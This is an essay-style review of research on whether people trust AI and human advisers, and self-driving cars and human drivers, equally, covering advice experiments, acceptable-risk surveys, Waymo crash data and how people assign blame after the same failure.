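Doubts about a machine's competence cannot fully explain why people prefer human advisers. MIT Sloan describes three experiments by So, Sussman and Yang in which people read that a human adviser and an AI adviser had comparable competence. Most still preferred the human and were willing to pay more for one. The preference reversed when getting help meant revealing something embarrassing. People apparently choose an adviser partly for what the conversation will be like, which may have little to do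 with whether they think the advice will lose them money.

The preference for humans does not always disappear when people have to make a decision. The University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024) describes a study in which Gertjan Verdickt and Francesco Stradi showed 3,600 Americans stock-market forecasts from human analysts, AI systems or both together. People adjusted their own expectations less when AI was involved, because they found those forecasts less credible. The study measured people's beliefs, not their investments, but a meta-analysis summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* also found a strong "human superiority effect" in decision-making.

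### A chatbot that steered people to the worse fund

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) found a difference in behaviour that favoured the chatbot over the human adviser. Participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every possible outcome, although the fees made this hard to see. Some decided alone, and others had advice from a chatbot or a human. The researchers controlled whether the adviser recommended the better or the worse fund. Participants who chose better were paid more, according to the University of Bayreuth (2026), where the research took place.

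Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) reports a study in which 3,700 participants chose between funds. A chatbot raised the share of correct choices by more than 20 percentage points when it promoted the better fund, and lowered it from 64% to 34% when it promoted the worse one. Telling people that the chatbot came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice did not weaken its influence. Human advisers, who also had incentives, moved people towards the fund they promoted, but significantly less than the chatbot did.

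People relied on the chatbot more, which matters to a bank's customers whatever the cause, but the experiment does not show how much of the difference came from knowing that the adviser was a machine. The humans and the chatbot wrote their own messages, whereas participants in the experiments by Logg and colleagues received identical advice under different labels. The chatbot may simply have made a better case. If so, people would have followed a human who sent the same messages just as readily.

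### High trust ratings and unchanged donations

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, measured how much the messages from AI and human advisers differ. Participants had a chance to win £97 in a lottery and decided beforehand how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 in a live text chat, some discussed it with another participant, and some decided alone. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

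Participants rated the chatbot as more trustworthy than the human advisers (d = 0.92) and its advice as more convincing (d = 0.91). If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.92 means that a randomly chosen rating of the chatbot would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a human about three times in four. The chatbot also wrote more, averaging 525 words per conversation compared with 64.5 from the human advisers, and more often gave facts about the charity and reasons for its recommendations.

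People advised by the chatbot donated £25.80 on average, those advised by a human donated £28.30, and those without advice donated £30.40. Chance could easily produce differences this small. The results are compatible with the chatbot-advised group giving anything from about £8 less than the human-advised group to about £3 more.

The donations do not show that people relied equally on the chatbot and the human advisers, even if they trusted the chatbot more, because both gave much the same advice. Chatbots that suggested an amount to donate suggested £36.70 on average, and humans suggested £35.90, so participants who followed every suggestion would have given almost the same amount in either group. Many participants had no suggestion to follow, since 36% of the chatbots and two-thirds of the humans never named an amount. Advisers also often endorsed what the participant wanted to do, which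 gave the participant little reason to change plans. The chatbot did this in 87% of conversations and the humans in 47%.

The chatbot seems to have adapted its suggestions to the people it was talking to. When the researchers asked the same model directly to make the decision, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. If it had argued for that in the conversations, the experiment would have been a much better test of whose advice people follow.

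The human comparison has a further weakness. Everyone who talked to the chatbot knew what it was, but only 64% of those who talked to a human believed they had, even though the researchers had promised participants that there was no deception. The rest may have been rating what they thought was a poor chatbot. This confusion does not explain the main results, because the gap in trust ratings and the lack of a difference in donations both remained when the researchers analysed only the participants who believed their human adviser was human.

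The human advisers in this experiment were strangers with no special knowledge of charities. People's stated trust in AI can be higher or lower than their trust in humans, depending on whether the human is a stranger or a professional. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) compares ratings of advice in the style of an AI, a financial expert and an online community. Participants rated the expert's advice above the AI's on nine of ten dimensions and thought it less likely to cause financial harm (d = 0.27). They did not trust the online community's advice more than the AI's, and they considered the community less knowledgeable.

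### Advisers that are always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how long people keep relying on a bad adviser, using reasoning questions rather than investments. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly about physics and probability, each with two possible answers. Students in an earlier trial got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. On the first four questions it was always right, right half the time or always wrong, and the researchers used the fifth to measure how far people still followed it.

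When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21%. Without this feedback, the wrong assistant persuaded people 48% of the time and the right one 38%, a difference that could be due to chance, so participants could not tell the assistants apart by arguing with them. They trusted the wrong assistant too much, but this is understandable because people who do no better than guessing are unlikely to notice that someone else is wrong.

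Only the fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones. Its advisers had been right either every time or half the time in the earlier conversations, and participants received feedback throughout. AI advisers persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%, a reliance gap of minus 18 points. A good record also helped the AI advisers more than the human ones. These results alone cannot show that people trust an always-wrong machine more than an always-wrong person, because no human adviser in the study was always wrong.

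As in the Bayreuth experiment, the humans and the AI composed their own arguments, so some of the 18 points may reflect the quality of the arguments. In the third experiment in the series, people were much less likely to follow the AI when it only stated an answer than when it discussed the question with them, which supports this explanation. A human who was always wrong but argued as fluently as the AI might have been just as persuasive.

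### Small losses and serious danger

The sums in all these games are small. Alarcon and colleagues' participants could lose at most $13 in one round, out of money they had just received, and the participants in the donation experiment were dividing a prize they might never win. People who lend $13 to a robot may not be willing to trust one with their lives.

Experiments with small stakes are especially bad for detecting a fear of rare disasters. Suppose someone believes that a robot is 1 percentage point more likely than a person to lose everything she entrusts to it. On a loan of $13, that extra risk would cost her 13 cents on average, so she might lend both the same amount. If she lent the robot slightly less, an experiment with a few dozen people would never detect the difference. But if she believed that a driverless car had an extra 1% chance of killing her on each trip, she would never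 get in. Equal loans are therefore good evidence that people don't expect the machine to fail much more often in general, but very weak evidence about whether they fear an unlikely catastrophe.

Another difficulty is that the robot has no use for the money, which could lead people to send it either more or less than they would send a human. Many people dislike losing money through betrayal more than losing the same amount by chance, which economists call betrayal aversion. They might send a robot more if they see its decision as closer to chance than to betrayal. But people also send money partly out of generosity, and there is little point in being generous to a robot. If these two effects cancel out, people will send equal amounts to humans and robots for reasons unrelated to how reliable they think either is.

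Schniter and colleagues partly addressed this with another version of their game, in which a robot made the decision but another human's earnings depended on it, so a generous sender could benefit a person. The exploitation results are also less surprising given that a player who takes money from a machine may reasonably think nobody is worse off.

In most dangerous situations, the worry is that a machine will make a mistake. The trust game mainly tests whether a partner will share money, so it is a poor model of these situations even when the sums are large. The investment experiments are more relevant because people follow an adviser's recommendation only if they think it is sound. The maze experiment is also more relevant because the clumsy runner's failures cost people money without suggesting bad faith.

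There is little sign that small payments shift people toward human advice. Sharan and Romano (2020), in *The effects of personality and locus of control on trust in humans*, had 171 unpaid volunteers guess whether the next card would be higher or lower than the last. Some were told that the suggestions they received came from an AI, and others that they came from earlier participants. All the suggestions were random, but people followed those attributed to the AI more often and said they believed them more. In some of the experiments with incentives, people relied on human and AI advice about equally, and in others they relied more on the AI's. The tasks differ too much to show how stakes affect trust, and the largest prize, £97, is too small to show how people would choose if they stood to lose their savings.

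## How safe a self-driving car must be compared with a human driver

Researchers can ask volunteers to risk $13 on a robot but not to risk their lives in a self-driving car, so most studies describe a risk of death and ask people whether they would accept it. This lets researchers state exactly the same risk for a human-driven car and a self-driving one, but they mostly learn what people say they would accept rather than how they act.

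### From acceptance rates to "four to five times as safe"

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 residents of the Chinese city of Tianjin. They randomly assigned 239 people to judge human-driven cars and 260 to judge self-driving cars. Everyone first read statistics on road deaths and injuries. Then, for each of a series of death rates, from one person in 1,000 each year to one in 10 million, they chose between "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" and "fully accept".

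Both groups judged the same rates, and nobody had to say how much safer a self-driving car should be. Liu and colleagues inferred that from the difference between the groups. They calculated the share of people at each death rate who chose "easy to accept" or "fully accept", and fitted a curve to those shares for each kind of car. A follow-up by Liu, Wang and Vincent, *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, gives the equations:

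human-driven: share accepting = −0.079 × ln(death rate) − 0.535

self-driving: share accepting = −0.072 × ln(death rate) − 0.539

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the death rate is a fraction, so 2.1 deaths a year per million people is 0.0000021. At that rate, the first equation gives 0.50, meaning that half of people would accept the risk from human-driven cars. The second gives 0.40 for self-driving cars.

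The last step is to run the equations backwards. Half of people would accept self-driving cars if deaths fell to about 0.5 per million, roughly a quarter of the rate that half would accept from human-driven cars. The same calculation for other levels of acceptance gives these results:

| Share accepting the risk | Human-driven cars, deaths per million people a year | Self-driving cars, deaths per million people a year | Ratio |
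|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27 | 8.1 | 3.3 |
| 40% | 7.5 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.50 | 4.3 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.12 | 4.9 |
| 70% | 0.17 | 0.030 | 5.6 |
| 80% | 0.048 | 0.0075 | 6.4 |

The ratios average 4.7, which is the source of "four to five times as safe". A car four times as safe as a human driver causes a quarter as many deaths, a cut of 75%, and a car five times as safe causes a fifth as many, a cut of 80%.

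The highest ratios are the least certain. The lowest death rate in the questionnaire was 0.1 per million, so three of the figures in the last two rows come from extending the curves below that. The ratios in the other four rows average about 4.

The multiple is also large partly because people's answers depended little on the death rate. According to the second equation, cutting deaths to a tenth would persuade only about 17 more people in every 100 to accept self-driving cars, so deaths must fall to a quarter to close a 10-point gap in acceptance. If people had responded twice as strongly to the death rate, the same gap would have implied that self-driving cars needed to be only twice as safe. Liu, Wang and Vincent acknowledge that people struggle with very small numbers, which could have affected the curves.

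People found self-driving cars as acceptable as human-driven cars when the self-driving cars' death rate was 75 to 80% lower. Both rates were hypothetical and far below the current one, but a press release from the Society for Risk Analysis, *Self-driving cars must reduce traffic fatalities by at least 75 percent* (2018), describes the target as a 75 to 80% cut in current traffic deaths. The World Health Organization estimated China's rate at the time at 188 deaths per million people a year, about 90 times what half of the respondents would accept from human-driven cars. On the fitted curve, only about 14% would accept the current rate. Self-driving cars would need to be between two and three times as safe as today's traffic to be acceptable to 14% of people, and more than 300 times as safe to be acceptable to half.

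Liu and colleagues call that second, much stricter standard "broadly acceptable" and the four-to-five-times standard "tolerable". People travel by car even though they call the risk unacceptable, so neither standard predicts well when they would ride in a self-driving car.

The follow-up repeated the survey with 549 South Koreans, whose ratio for deaths averaged 5.5. For crashes that only injured someone, the ratio averaged 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China. For crashes that only damaged property, it was 3.5 in both countries. People in both countries consistently wanted self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers, but how much safer varied a good deal.

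### A taxi driver with the same safety record

The surveys in Tianjin and South Korea asked about traffic in general, but Liu, Wang and Vincent also tested something closer to the choice between a taxi and a driverless car. They asked 292 students at a Chinese university to imagine taking a taxi. Some read that the taxi driver was as safe as human drivers are on average, and others read the same about a self-driving car. Although the stated risk was the same, trust averaged 6.4 for the driver and 5.4 for the car on a ten-point scale. Among 273 South Korean students, the averages were 6.2 and 5.1.

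The South Korean students were also less willing to ride in the self-driving taxi, rating their willingness at 4.6, compared with 6.1 for the taxi with a human driver. They reported more fear and dread of the self-driving taxi, averaging 6.4, compared with 3.5 for the human driver. Differences in fear accounted for more of the reluctance to ride than differences in trust did.

The researchers then told another 120 South Koreans that the self-driving taxi was five times as safe as the average driver. Trust rose to 6.0 and willingness to ride to 5.6, and chance could explain the remaining differences from the human driver's ratings. This fits the earlier estimate, but nobody rated a taxi that was two or three times as safe, so a smaller improvement might have been enough. Fear, at 5.4, was still higher than with the human driver.

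Some students may have doubted the safety figure for such a new technology and thought the self-driving taxi was more dangerous, despite the instructions. The students were also told that the car had no steering wheel or pedals and that passengers could not intervene, so some of the gap may come from having less control than in an ordinary taxi.

### Believing that one drives better than average

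The RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated that allowing self-driving cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average driver, instead of waiting until they were nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) investigated why people might still want to wait for safer cars. People might distrust machines, or they might think they drive better than most people, which would lead them to set a high standard for human drivers too.

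In one study of ride-sharing, about half of a representative sample of 1,745 Americans said how much safer than the average human driver a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it. The others answered the same question about a human Uber or Lyft driver. Only 11% said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. People were less willing to accept a self-driving car than a human driver when both were 75% or 90% safer than average.

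All participants also estimated what percentage of accidents would disappear if all Americans drove like them. The median answer was 66%, which amounts to rating oneself about three times as safe as the average driver.

Suppose that over the same distance the average driver has 100 crashes and a self-driving car has 50. A woman who gives the median answer believes she would have only 34, so the car looks nearly 50% more dangerous to her than driving herself. If she is actually an average driver, she is turning down a chance to halve her risk. She may have nothing against machines, since she would turn down a human chauffeur with 50 crashes for the same reason.

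Most drivers can be safer than average if a few very bad ones cause a large share of the crashes. If nine drivers have one crash each over the same distance and the tenth has 11, the average is two. A self-driving car with 1.5 crashes over that distance would be 25% safer than the average driver, but nine of the ten drivers would still be safer driving themselves.

Shariff and colleagues' second study avoided this problem by asking people what percentage of American drivers they were safer than. Only half of drivers can be safer than the median driver, no matter how skewed crash rates are. The median answer among 896 people was 76%, which means many of them overestimated how safely they drive.

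The third study, with 1,925 people recruited online, measures how much of the demand is specific to machines. On average, people wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%. The median driver is safer than 50%, so people wanted even a human driver to be 18 points above the median. Only the further 11 points they wanted from a machine are a trust gap. Those 11 points cannot be converted into a multiple like "four times as safe" without knowing how crash rates vary among drivers.

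Some people were more lenient with the machine. In the second study, 19 people said they would ride in a self-driving car even if it ranked among the least safe 1% of drivers, while only one person said the same of a human driver. Shariff and colleagues suspect that the 19 were enthusiasts who wanted to try the technology.

People who rated their own driving more highly also demanded more of self-driving cars, but the third study casts doubt on whether their self-ratings caused those demands. Half of the participants learned that people tend to overestimate their abilities, including how safely they drive. Those participants rated themselves safer than 61% of drivers, compared with 73% in the other group. They also lowered their standard for human drivers, but their standard for self-driving cars hardly changed. Perhaps some people give high numbers on any 100-point scale, which would make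 the two answers rise together even if neither affected the other.

Shariff and colleagues also suggest that people react especially badly when something that is supposed to protect them causes harm. They describe earlier research in which participants preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of being ineffective to one with a 1% chance of being ineffective and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. The combined chance of failure or harm was nearly twice as high with the vaccine they preferred. A company that advertises self-driving cars as lifesavers might provoke a similar reaction when one kills someone, but the three studies did not test this.

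Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, found that most of the US drivers in an online sample would feel reasonably safe riding in a self-driving car, buy one or allow such cars on public roads only if the cars were safer than the drivers believed themselves to be. Nees did not ask how safe another person would have to be to drive them, so the result could reflect distrust of machines, a reluctance to let anyone else drive, or both.

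These studies use different human standards:

| Study | Human standard | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, Yang and Xu | Human-driven traffic in general | Self-driving cars must be four to five times as safe |
| Liu, Wang and Vincent | A taxi driver of average safety | An equally safe self-driving taxi gets about one point less trust out of ten |
| Shariff and colleagues | A ride-share driver, with safety measured against other drivers | The self-driving car must beat 79% of drivers and the human 68% |
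| Nees | One's own driving | Most people want the car to be safer than they think they are |

A car can meet one of these standards and fail another. A car owner deciding whether to give up driving will naturally compare the machine's driving with her own, but a passenger choosing between two taxis has no reason to consider how well she drives.

Pedestrians and cyclists see the comparison differently, because human drivers put them at risk without giving them any control. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a study in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed self-driving cars more favourably than regular drivers did. The paper also criticises researchers for usually asking how risky people find self-driving cars and much less often how risky they find the human drivers around them.

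### Behaviour in simulators and driverless taxis

*Investigating Differences in Behavior and Brain in Human-Human and Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interactions* (Unni, Trende and colleagues, 2022) used a driving simulator to study how people act around self-driving cars. Participants turned left across a stream of oncoming traffic. A driver who turns in front of a car relies on it to brake if she has misjudged the gap, so turning into a smaller gap suggests more trust.

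The analysis covers 12 people, who made 100 turns each. They waited at a stop sign for gaps of one to six seconds, and earned a €1 bonus for every ten junctions they completed within five and a half minutes. About 15% of the oncoming cars were self-driving. These were always yellow and had nobody visible inside. The researchers told participants that the self-driving cars drove defensively and braked faster than human drivers, but all the cars behaved identically.

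Participants did not leave significantly smaller gaps in front of the self-driving cars than in front of the human-driven ones. The gaps they accepted in front of self-driving cars varied less, which Unni and colleagues take as a sign that participants were more certain of their decisions. But if participants turned in front of self-driving cars in proportion to those cars' share of the traffic, each did so only about 15 times, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference in gap size. In an earlier simulator study by Trende and colleagues, drivers under time pressure were more likely to turn in front of a self-driving car than a human-driven one.

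Even a clear difference would not have answered the question about equal risk, because participants had been given a good reason to think that cutting in front of a self-driving car was safer. Someone who cuts in may be relying on the machine's caution, just as players in the prisoner's dilemma rely on a machine to cooperate. The team also recorded brain activity and could use it to predict, with 67% accuracy, which kind of car a participant was turning in front of. This result is hard to interpret as trust, because the two kinds of car also differed in colour.

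*Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* (Rovira, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019) examines how the circumstances of a journey affect trust. In the study, 138 people read eight short stories about someone using a self-driving car. The stories varied in whether the journey succeeded or failed, whether the driving risk was lower or higher, and whether the person had a physical impairment. In one, the car takes a healthy woman five miles to the library. In another, a woman with a broken foot is heading home when the car drives through the cones closing a motorway entrance, hits some of them and parks itself.

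People trusted the car less when it failed. After a failure, they trusted it more if the journey was low-risk and the person in the car was unimpaired. They were rating imagined journeys, so the results don't measure behaviour, and none of the journeys had a human chauffeur.

In *An Exploration of Users’ Trust in and Willingness to Pay*, Wang, Hu and colleagues took 30 people on their first ride in a commercial driverless taxi in Guangzhou, China, in late 2023. The ride covered about 15 kilometres of ordinary city roads and lasted around 40 minutes. Average trust rose by 0.74 points on a seven-point scale. Men, but not women, also became more willing to pay for such rides.

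All the rides went smoothly, and two experimenters sat in the car, which may have reassured the passengers. The participants were young, with an average age of 25, and had agreed to ride in a driverless taxi. Nobody took a comparable ride with an unfamiliar human driver, so the study does not show that the trust gap narrowed.

### Safety records and public trust in 2026

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had logged 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. This makes its cars 5.6 times as safe on this measure, more than the four to five times that Liu and colleagues' respondents implicitly demanded, although their figure was for deaths. Crashes that seriously injured or killed someone were 95% less common.

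The injury figure adjusts for crashes that human drivers never report to the police. Waymo's analysis treats airbag deployments as needing no such adjustment, and they also show an 82% reduction. Injury crashes were 90% less common in San Francisco, which makes the cars ten times as safe as human drivers by that measure, but only 65% less common in Los Angeles, or about three times as safe.

The human figures cover all local drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Waymo says there is not enough public data to compare its cars with taxi or ride-share drivers in the same way, so a passenger cannot tell from these figures how much safer she would be than in an ordinary taxi. The comparison also leaves out motorways. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

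Injury crashes also do not show how often people die. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough for a reliable comparison. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and roughly 37,000 people died on US roads in 2018, which suggests a little over one death per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers covering Waymo's distance would cause about three deaths. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 4% chance of causing no deaths over that distance. The best road evidence therefore does not yet settle the question that people in Tianjin answered, which was about deaths.

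Roughly one in fourteen of the 8,567 US adults surveyed in February and March 2026 had ridden in a driverless car, according to Batur and Pendyala. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 5% of 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, had recently used a driverless ride service, and that most were sceptical of its safety.

Trust has not risen steadily with experience of the technology. In a 2025 American Automobile Association survey reported by Kelley Blue Book, 13% of adults said they would trust a self-driving car, up from 9% a year earlier but below the 15% of 2022. Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*, found that US drivers became less comfortable with robotaxis over those years but more comfortable with fully automated trains and subways,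 a pattern that a growing dislike of automation in general would not produce.

The low trust in these surveys does not show that people trust machines less than humans when the risk is equal. People answer based on how safe they believe the cars are, and many may not know or believe the crash figures. The questions also do not compare the cars with human drivers. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found that 73% of Britons were uneasy about driverless cars, but that figure alone cannot show how much of the unease is about machines.

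Ridership is a better measure of reliance than survey answers, but riders are not a random sample of the public. They live where the service operates, can afford it and are willing to try it. If 5% of a city's residents ride and all of them trust the cars, a survey of passengers would show complete trust, whatever the other 95% thought. The number of rides can also grow because the company adds cars or lowers prices, even if nobody's opinion changes.

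People's feelings about a service and their willingness to use it can move in opposite directions. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that Americans' impression of the company worsened in 2026 while more of them said they would consider using it. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most people in London feel uncomfortable about the cars but tend to believe they will one day be as safe as human-driven ones. The South Korean students similarly remained afraid of the much safer taxi.

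## How people judge a machine and a person after the same failure

The surveys on acceptable risk asked people about crashes that might happen. Other researchers describe a crash or other failure that has already happened, tell some participants that a person was in charge and others that a machine was, and ask them to judge the action. The harm is the same in both versions, so any difference in the judgements must come from what people think about the actor. These experiments measure blame and moral disapproval, which are related to trust but don't always match it.

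### The same scenario with a different actor

Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021), in *How Humans Judge Machines*, made dozens of these comparisons with 5,904 Americans recruited online. They randomly assigned each participant to read only about people or only about machines. Each participant read seven or eight scenarios, and 150 to 200 people judged each version. In most scenarios, participants rated how harmful, intentional and morally wrong the action was, how much they liked the person or machine, and whether they would hire them for a similar job.

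Each participant saw only one version, so they could not adjust their answers to look even-handed. But the two groups may have used the scales differently. For example, a person who calls a robot's action "extremely harmful" may be comparing it with what she expects of robots.

In one scenario, a tsunami is heading for a town of 10,000 people. A politician or an algorithm can either save half the town for certain or try to evacuate everyone, with a 50% chance of success. If nobody survives a failed evacuation, both options save 5,000 people on average.

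Some participants read that the politician or the algorithm tried to save everyone and failed. They liked the politician more and saw the algorithm's decision as more harmful. On average, they placed the politician's decision on the "right" side of the moral scale and the algorithm's identical decision on the "wrong" side. Hidalgo adds in *Trusting machines versus humans. We must understand the difference* that people wanted to hire the politician but not the algorithm.

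When the gamble succeeded, people still rated the politician more favourably than the algorithm, although both had saved the whole town. When either one took the safe option, people rated the two about the same on harm and morality and were about equally willing to hire them. The gap therefore appeared when the algorithm gambled, not whenever it made a life-and-death decision. Versions about a forest fire and a hurricane produced similar results.

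In another scenario, a supermarket chain's car swerves to avoid a falling tree, goes out of control and seriously injures a pedestrian on the pavement. People judged the action more harmful and less moral when the car was driverless. They were also more likely to say they would have done the same when the driver was human. The gap in perceived harm was smaller when the victim was a dog, or when a pedestrian or a dog ran in front of the car.

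The tsunami scenario gives the politician and the algorithm the same chance of success, but the car scenario does not specify how well either driver normally drives. Some participants may have concluded that a driverless car that loses control is defective, while a human driver who loses control has had bad luck.

### Intentions and outcomes

Hidalgo and colleagues summarise their results in a rule: people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. The rule comes from a statistical model of more than 27,000 responses, which predicts how wrong an action seems from how harmful and how intentional it seems. All three ratings run from 0 to 1, where a wrongness of 0 means "extremely right" and 1 means "extremely wrong". Leaving out the constants, the equations are:

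machine: wrongness = 0.345 × harm − 0.168 × intention + 0.303 × harm × intention

human: wrongness = 0.182 × harm − 0.163 × intention + 0.513 × harm × intention

The last term makes harm count for more when it seems intentional. Suppose the perceived harm of an action rises from 0.2 to 0.8. If the action seems accidental, with an intention of 0.1, its wrongness rises by 0.23 for a machine and 0.14 for a person. If it seems deliberate, with an intention of 0.9, the increases are 0.37 and 0.39. People make more allowance for accidents caused by a person than for those caused by a machine.

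Intention affects how people judge machines, though less than it affects how they judge humans. In the equations, when an action does the maximum harm, going from no intention to full intention adds 0.35 to the wrongness of a human's action and 0.14 to the wrongness of a machine's. Hidalgo goes further than the equations support when he writes, in Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, that intent is "irrelevant" when people judge machines.

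Outcomes also matter a great deal when people judge other people. Ratings of harm alone explain more than 40% of the variation in how wrong people judge an action to be, for both humans and machines, while ratings of intention alone explain 2% or less. Intention predicts little by itself because people can do good as well as harm on purpose.

Hidalgo and colleagues also acknowledge a weakness in the model, calling one of its assumptions "heroic". Participants rated harm and intention themselves, and their ratings differed between human and machine actors. Someone who dislikes machines might rate a machine's action as more harmful because the action already seems wrong to her, in which case the model has cause and effect backwards.

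### Scenarios that test the rule

People sometimes judged the human more harshly than the machine. In one scenario, a cleaner or a robot uses an old national flag to clean a bathroom floor and then throws it away. Participants thought the cleaner's act was more intentional and more wrong than the robot's, and they liked the cleaner less. They also judged a songwriter who plagiarised lyrics slightly more harshly than an AI that did, and a university recruiter who discriminated against Black or Hispanic applicants more harshly than an algorithm that did. The rule about intentions explains these results well, because people readily assume that a person who does such things means to. A simple dislike of machines would not produce them.

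An explanation based on intention fits the failed evacuation less well. Participants rated the decision as about equally intentional whoever made it, so the difference in how they judged the politician and the machine can't come from seeing more intention in one than in the other. They may have given the politician credit for wanting to save everyone, but they were rating whether the action was intentional, which is different from whether the motive was good.

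In the car accidents, people saw the driverless car's action as slightly more intentional than the human driver's, even though a falling tree or a pedestrian had set off the accident. Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that people treat the same accident as misfortune when a person is driving and as an error when a machine is.

Two scenarios about policing fit the rule worst. In one, a police officer or an AI system shoots a foreign businessman mistaken for a terrorist. In the other, a police ambush turns into a shoot-out that kills or injures bystanders. Participants rated these actions as very harmful and very wrong, just as they had rated the discrimination, but here they judged the machine more harshly than the human.

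Across the scenarios, people tended to judge machines more harshly when someone was physically hurt and humans more harshly when someone was treated unfairly. Differences in perceived intention explain most of the gap in the unfairness scenarios but do not explain the gap in the physical ones. Perceived intention is therefore least helpful for explaining how people judge accidents with dangerous machines, where trust matters most.

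People do not always judge the machine more harshly when someone is physically harmed. In an experiment in the book's appendix, a repairman or a repair robot must decide whether to divert a runaway mine train so that it kills one miner instead of four. Hidalgo and colleagues asked 711 people to rate the blame each deserved, from 0 to 100. Among the half who were not told about any relationship between the agent and the lone miner, blame averaged 45 for the human and 37 for the robot. People did not make the allowances for the repairman that they made for a driver who swerved, perhaps because the repairman's choice about who should die was deliberate.

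### Two drivers in one car

A human and a machine share the driving in a partly automated car, so people have to decide both how much blame there is and how to divide it. Two research teams reached conclusions that look contradictory.

Liu and Du (2021) asked participants to judge imaginary crashes of partly automated cars. According to the Society for Risk Analysis's *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, participants blamed the automation and its manufacturer more for a crash the automation caused than they blamed the driver for a crash the driver caused. They also considered the automation's crash more severe and thought its victim deserved more compensation, whether the victim was injured or killed. The researchers suspect that crashes caused by automation provoke stronger negative emotions, which increase the blame.

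Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked Americans about cars with a main driver and a backup driver, each either human or machine. The backup is supposed to correct the main driver's mistakes. In one crash, the main driver is on a safe course, but the backup swerves and kills a pedestrian. In the other, the main driver heads towards a pedestrian and the backup fails to intervene, so both have made a mistake.

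Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame and how far each had caused the death. An earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), gives the combined averages for the 786 people in the first study:

| Main driver and backup | Only the backup errs: main driver | Only the backup errs: backup | Both err: main driver | Both err: backup |
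|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 21 | 84 | 74 | 74 |
| Human and machine | 19 | 84 | 78 | 53 |
| Machine and human | 16 | 87 | 57 | 73 |
| Machine and machine | 22 | 81 | 68 | 69 |

When only the backup erred, people blamed it about equally whether it was a human or a machine. When a human and a machine both erred, the machine got 24 points less blame as the backup and 16 points less as the main driver. The human got about as much blame as in a car with two human drivers. People seem to have blamed the machine less because a person was involved, without blaming that person much more.

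Another study by Awad and colleagues included cars with a single driver, either a human or a machine. When that driver failed to swerve and killed a pedestrian, the ratings averaged 76 for both. This is the most direct comparison of the same mistake in the series.

Much of the apparent conflict comes from how many drivers were at fault. Liu and Du compared a crash caused by the automation with one caused by the human, while Awad and colleagues found that people blamed the machine less only when both had failed. *When both human and machine drivers make mistakes* (Zhai, Gao and colleagues, 2023) supports this explanation. Peng Liu, who led the earlier research on crashes with one driver at fault, was also on this team, which found that people held the human test driver more responsible than the manufacturer when both the human and the machine had erred.

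The studies still disagree about crashes with one culprit. Liu and Du found that people blamed the automation more than the human driver, while Awad and colleagues found equal blame. Mentioning the manufacturer probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because in Awad and colleagues' study with single drivers, some participants judged the company and others judged the car, and their combined average still matched the human's. Hidalgo and colleagues point out that outside events caused the car accidents in their own scenarios, whereas the drivers in Awad and colleagues' scenarios made mistakes. This difference could matter when comparing experiments, because people may excuse a human for bad luck but not for a driving mistake.

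When a human and a machine both fail, people may blame the human because the human had a chance to prevent the crash. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* describes a study in which participants mainly blamed the driver, even though they accepted that the driver had become less aware of the road and less able to intervene. The paper also cites studies in which people shifted responsibility towards the vehicle or its manufacturer when the driver could not override it. But a duty to supervise cannot be the whole explanation, because people still blamed the machine less in the car where it was the backup and its job was to supervise the human main driver.

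In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, people held a human driver much more responsible for a crash than the AI assistant that had been helping (d = 1.19). When there was no crash, they held the two about equally responsible for the good outcome.

When both a person and a machine fail, people consistently blame the machine less, but the size of the difference varies a good deal. In the 2020 paper, it was about 17 points in each of the first two studies, 11 in a later one with 375 people, and less than 3 in the largest, with 2,000. It was less than 4 when the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. A manufacturer or a court therefore could not rely on a difference of any particular size.

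### Easy, unfamiliar and difficult situations

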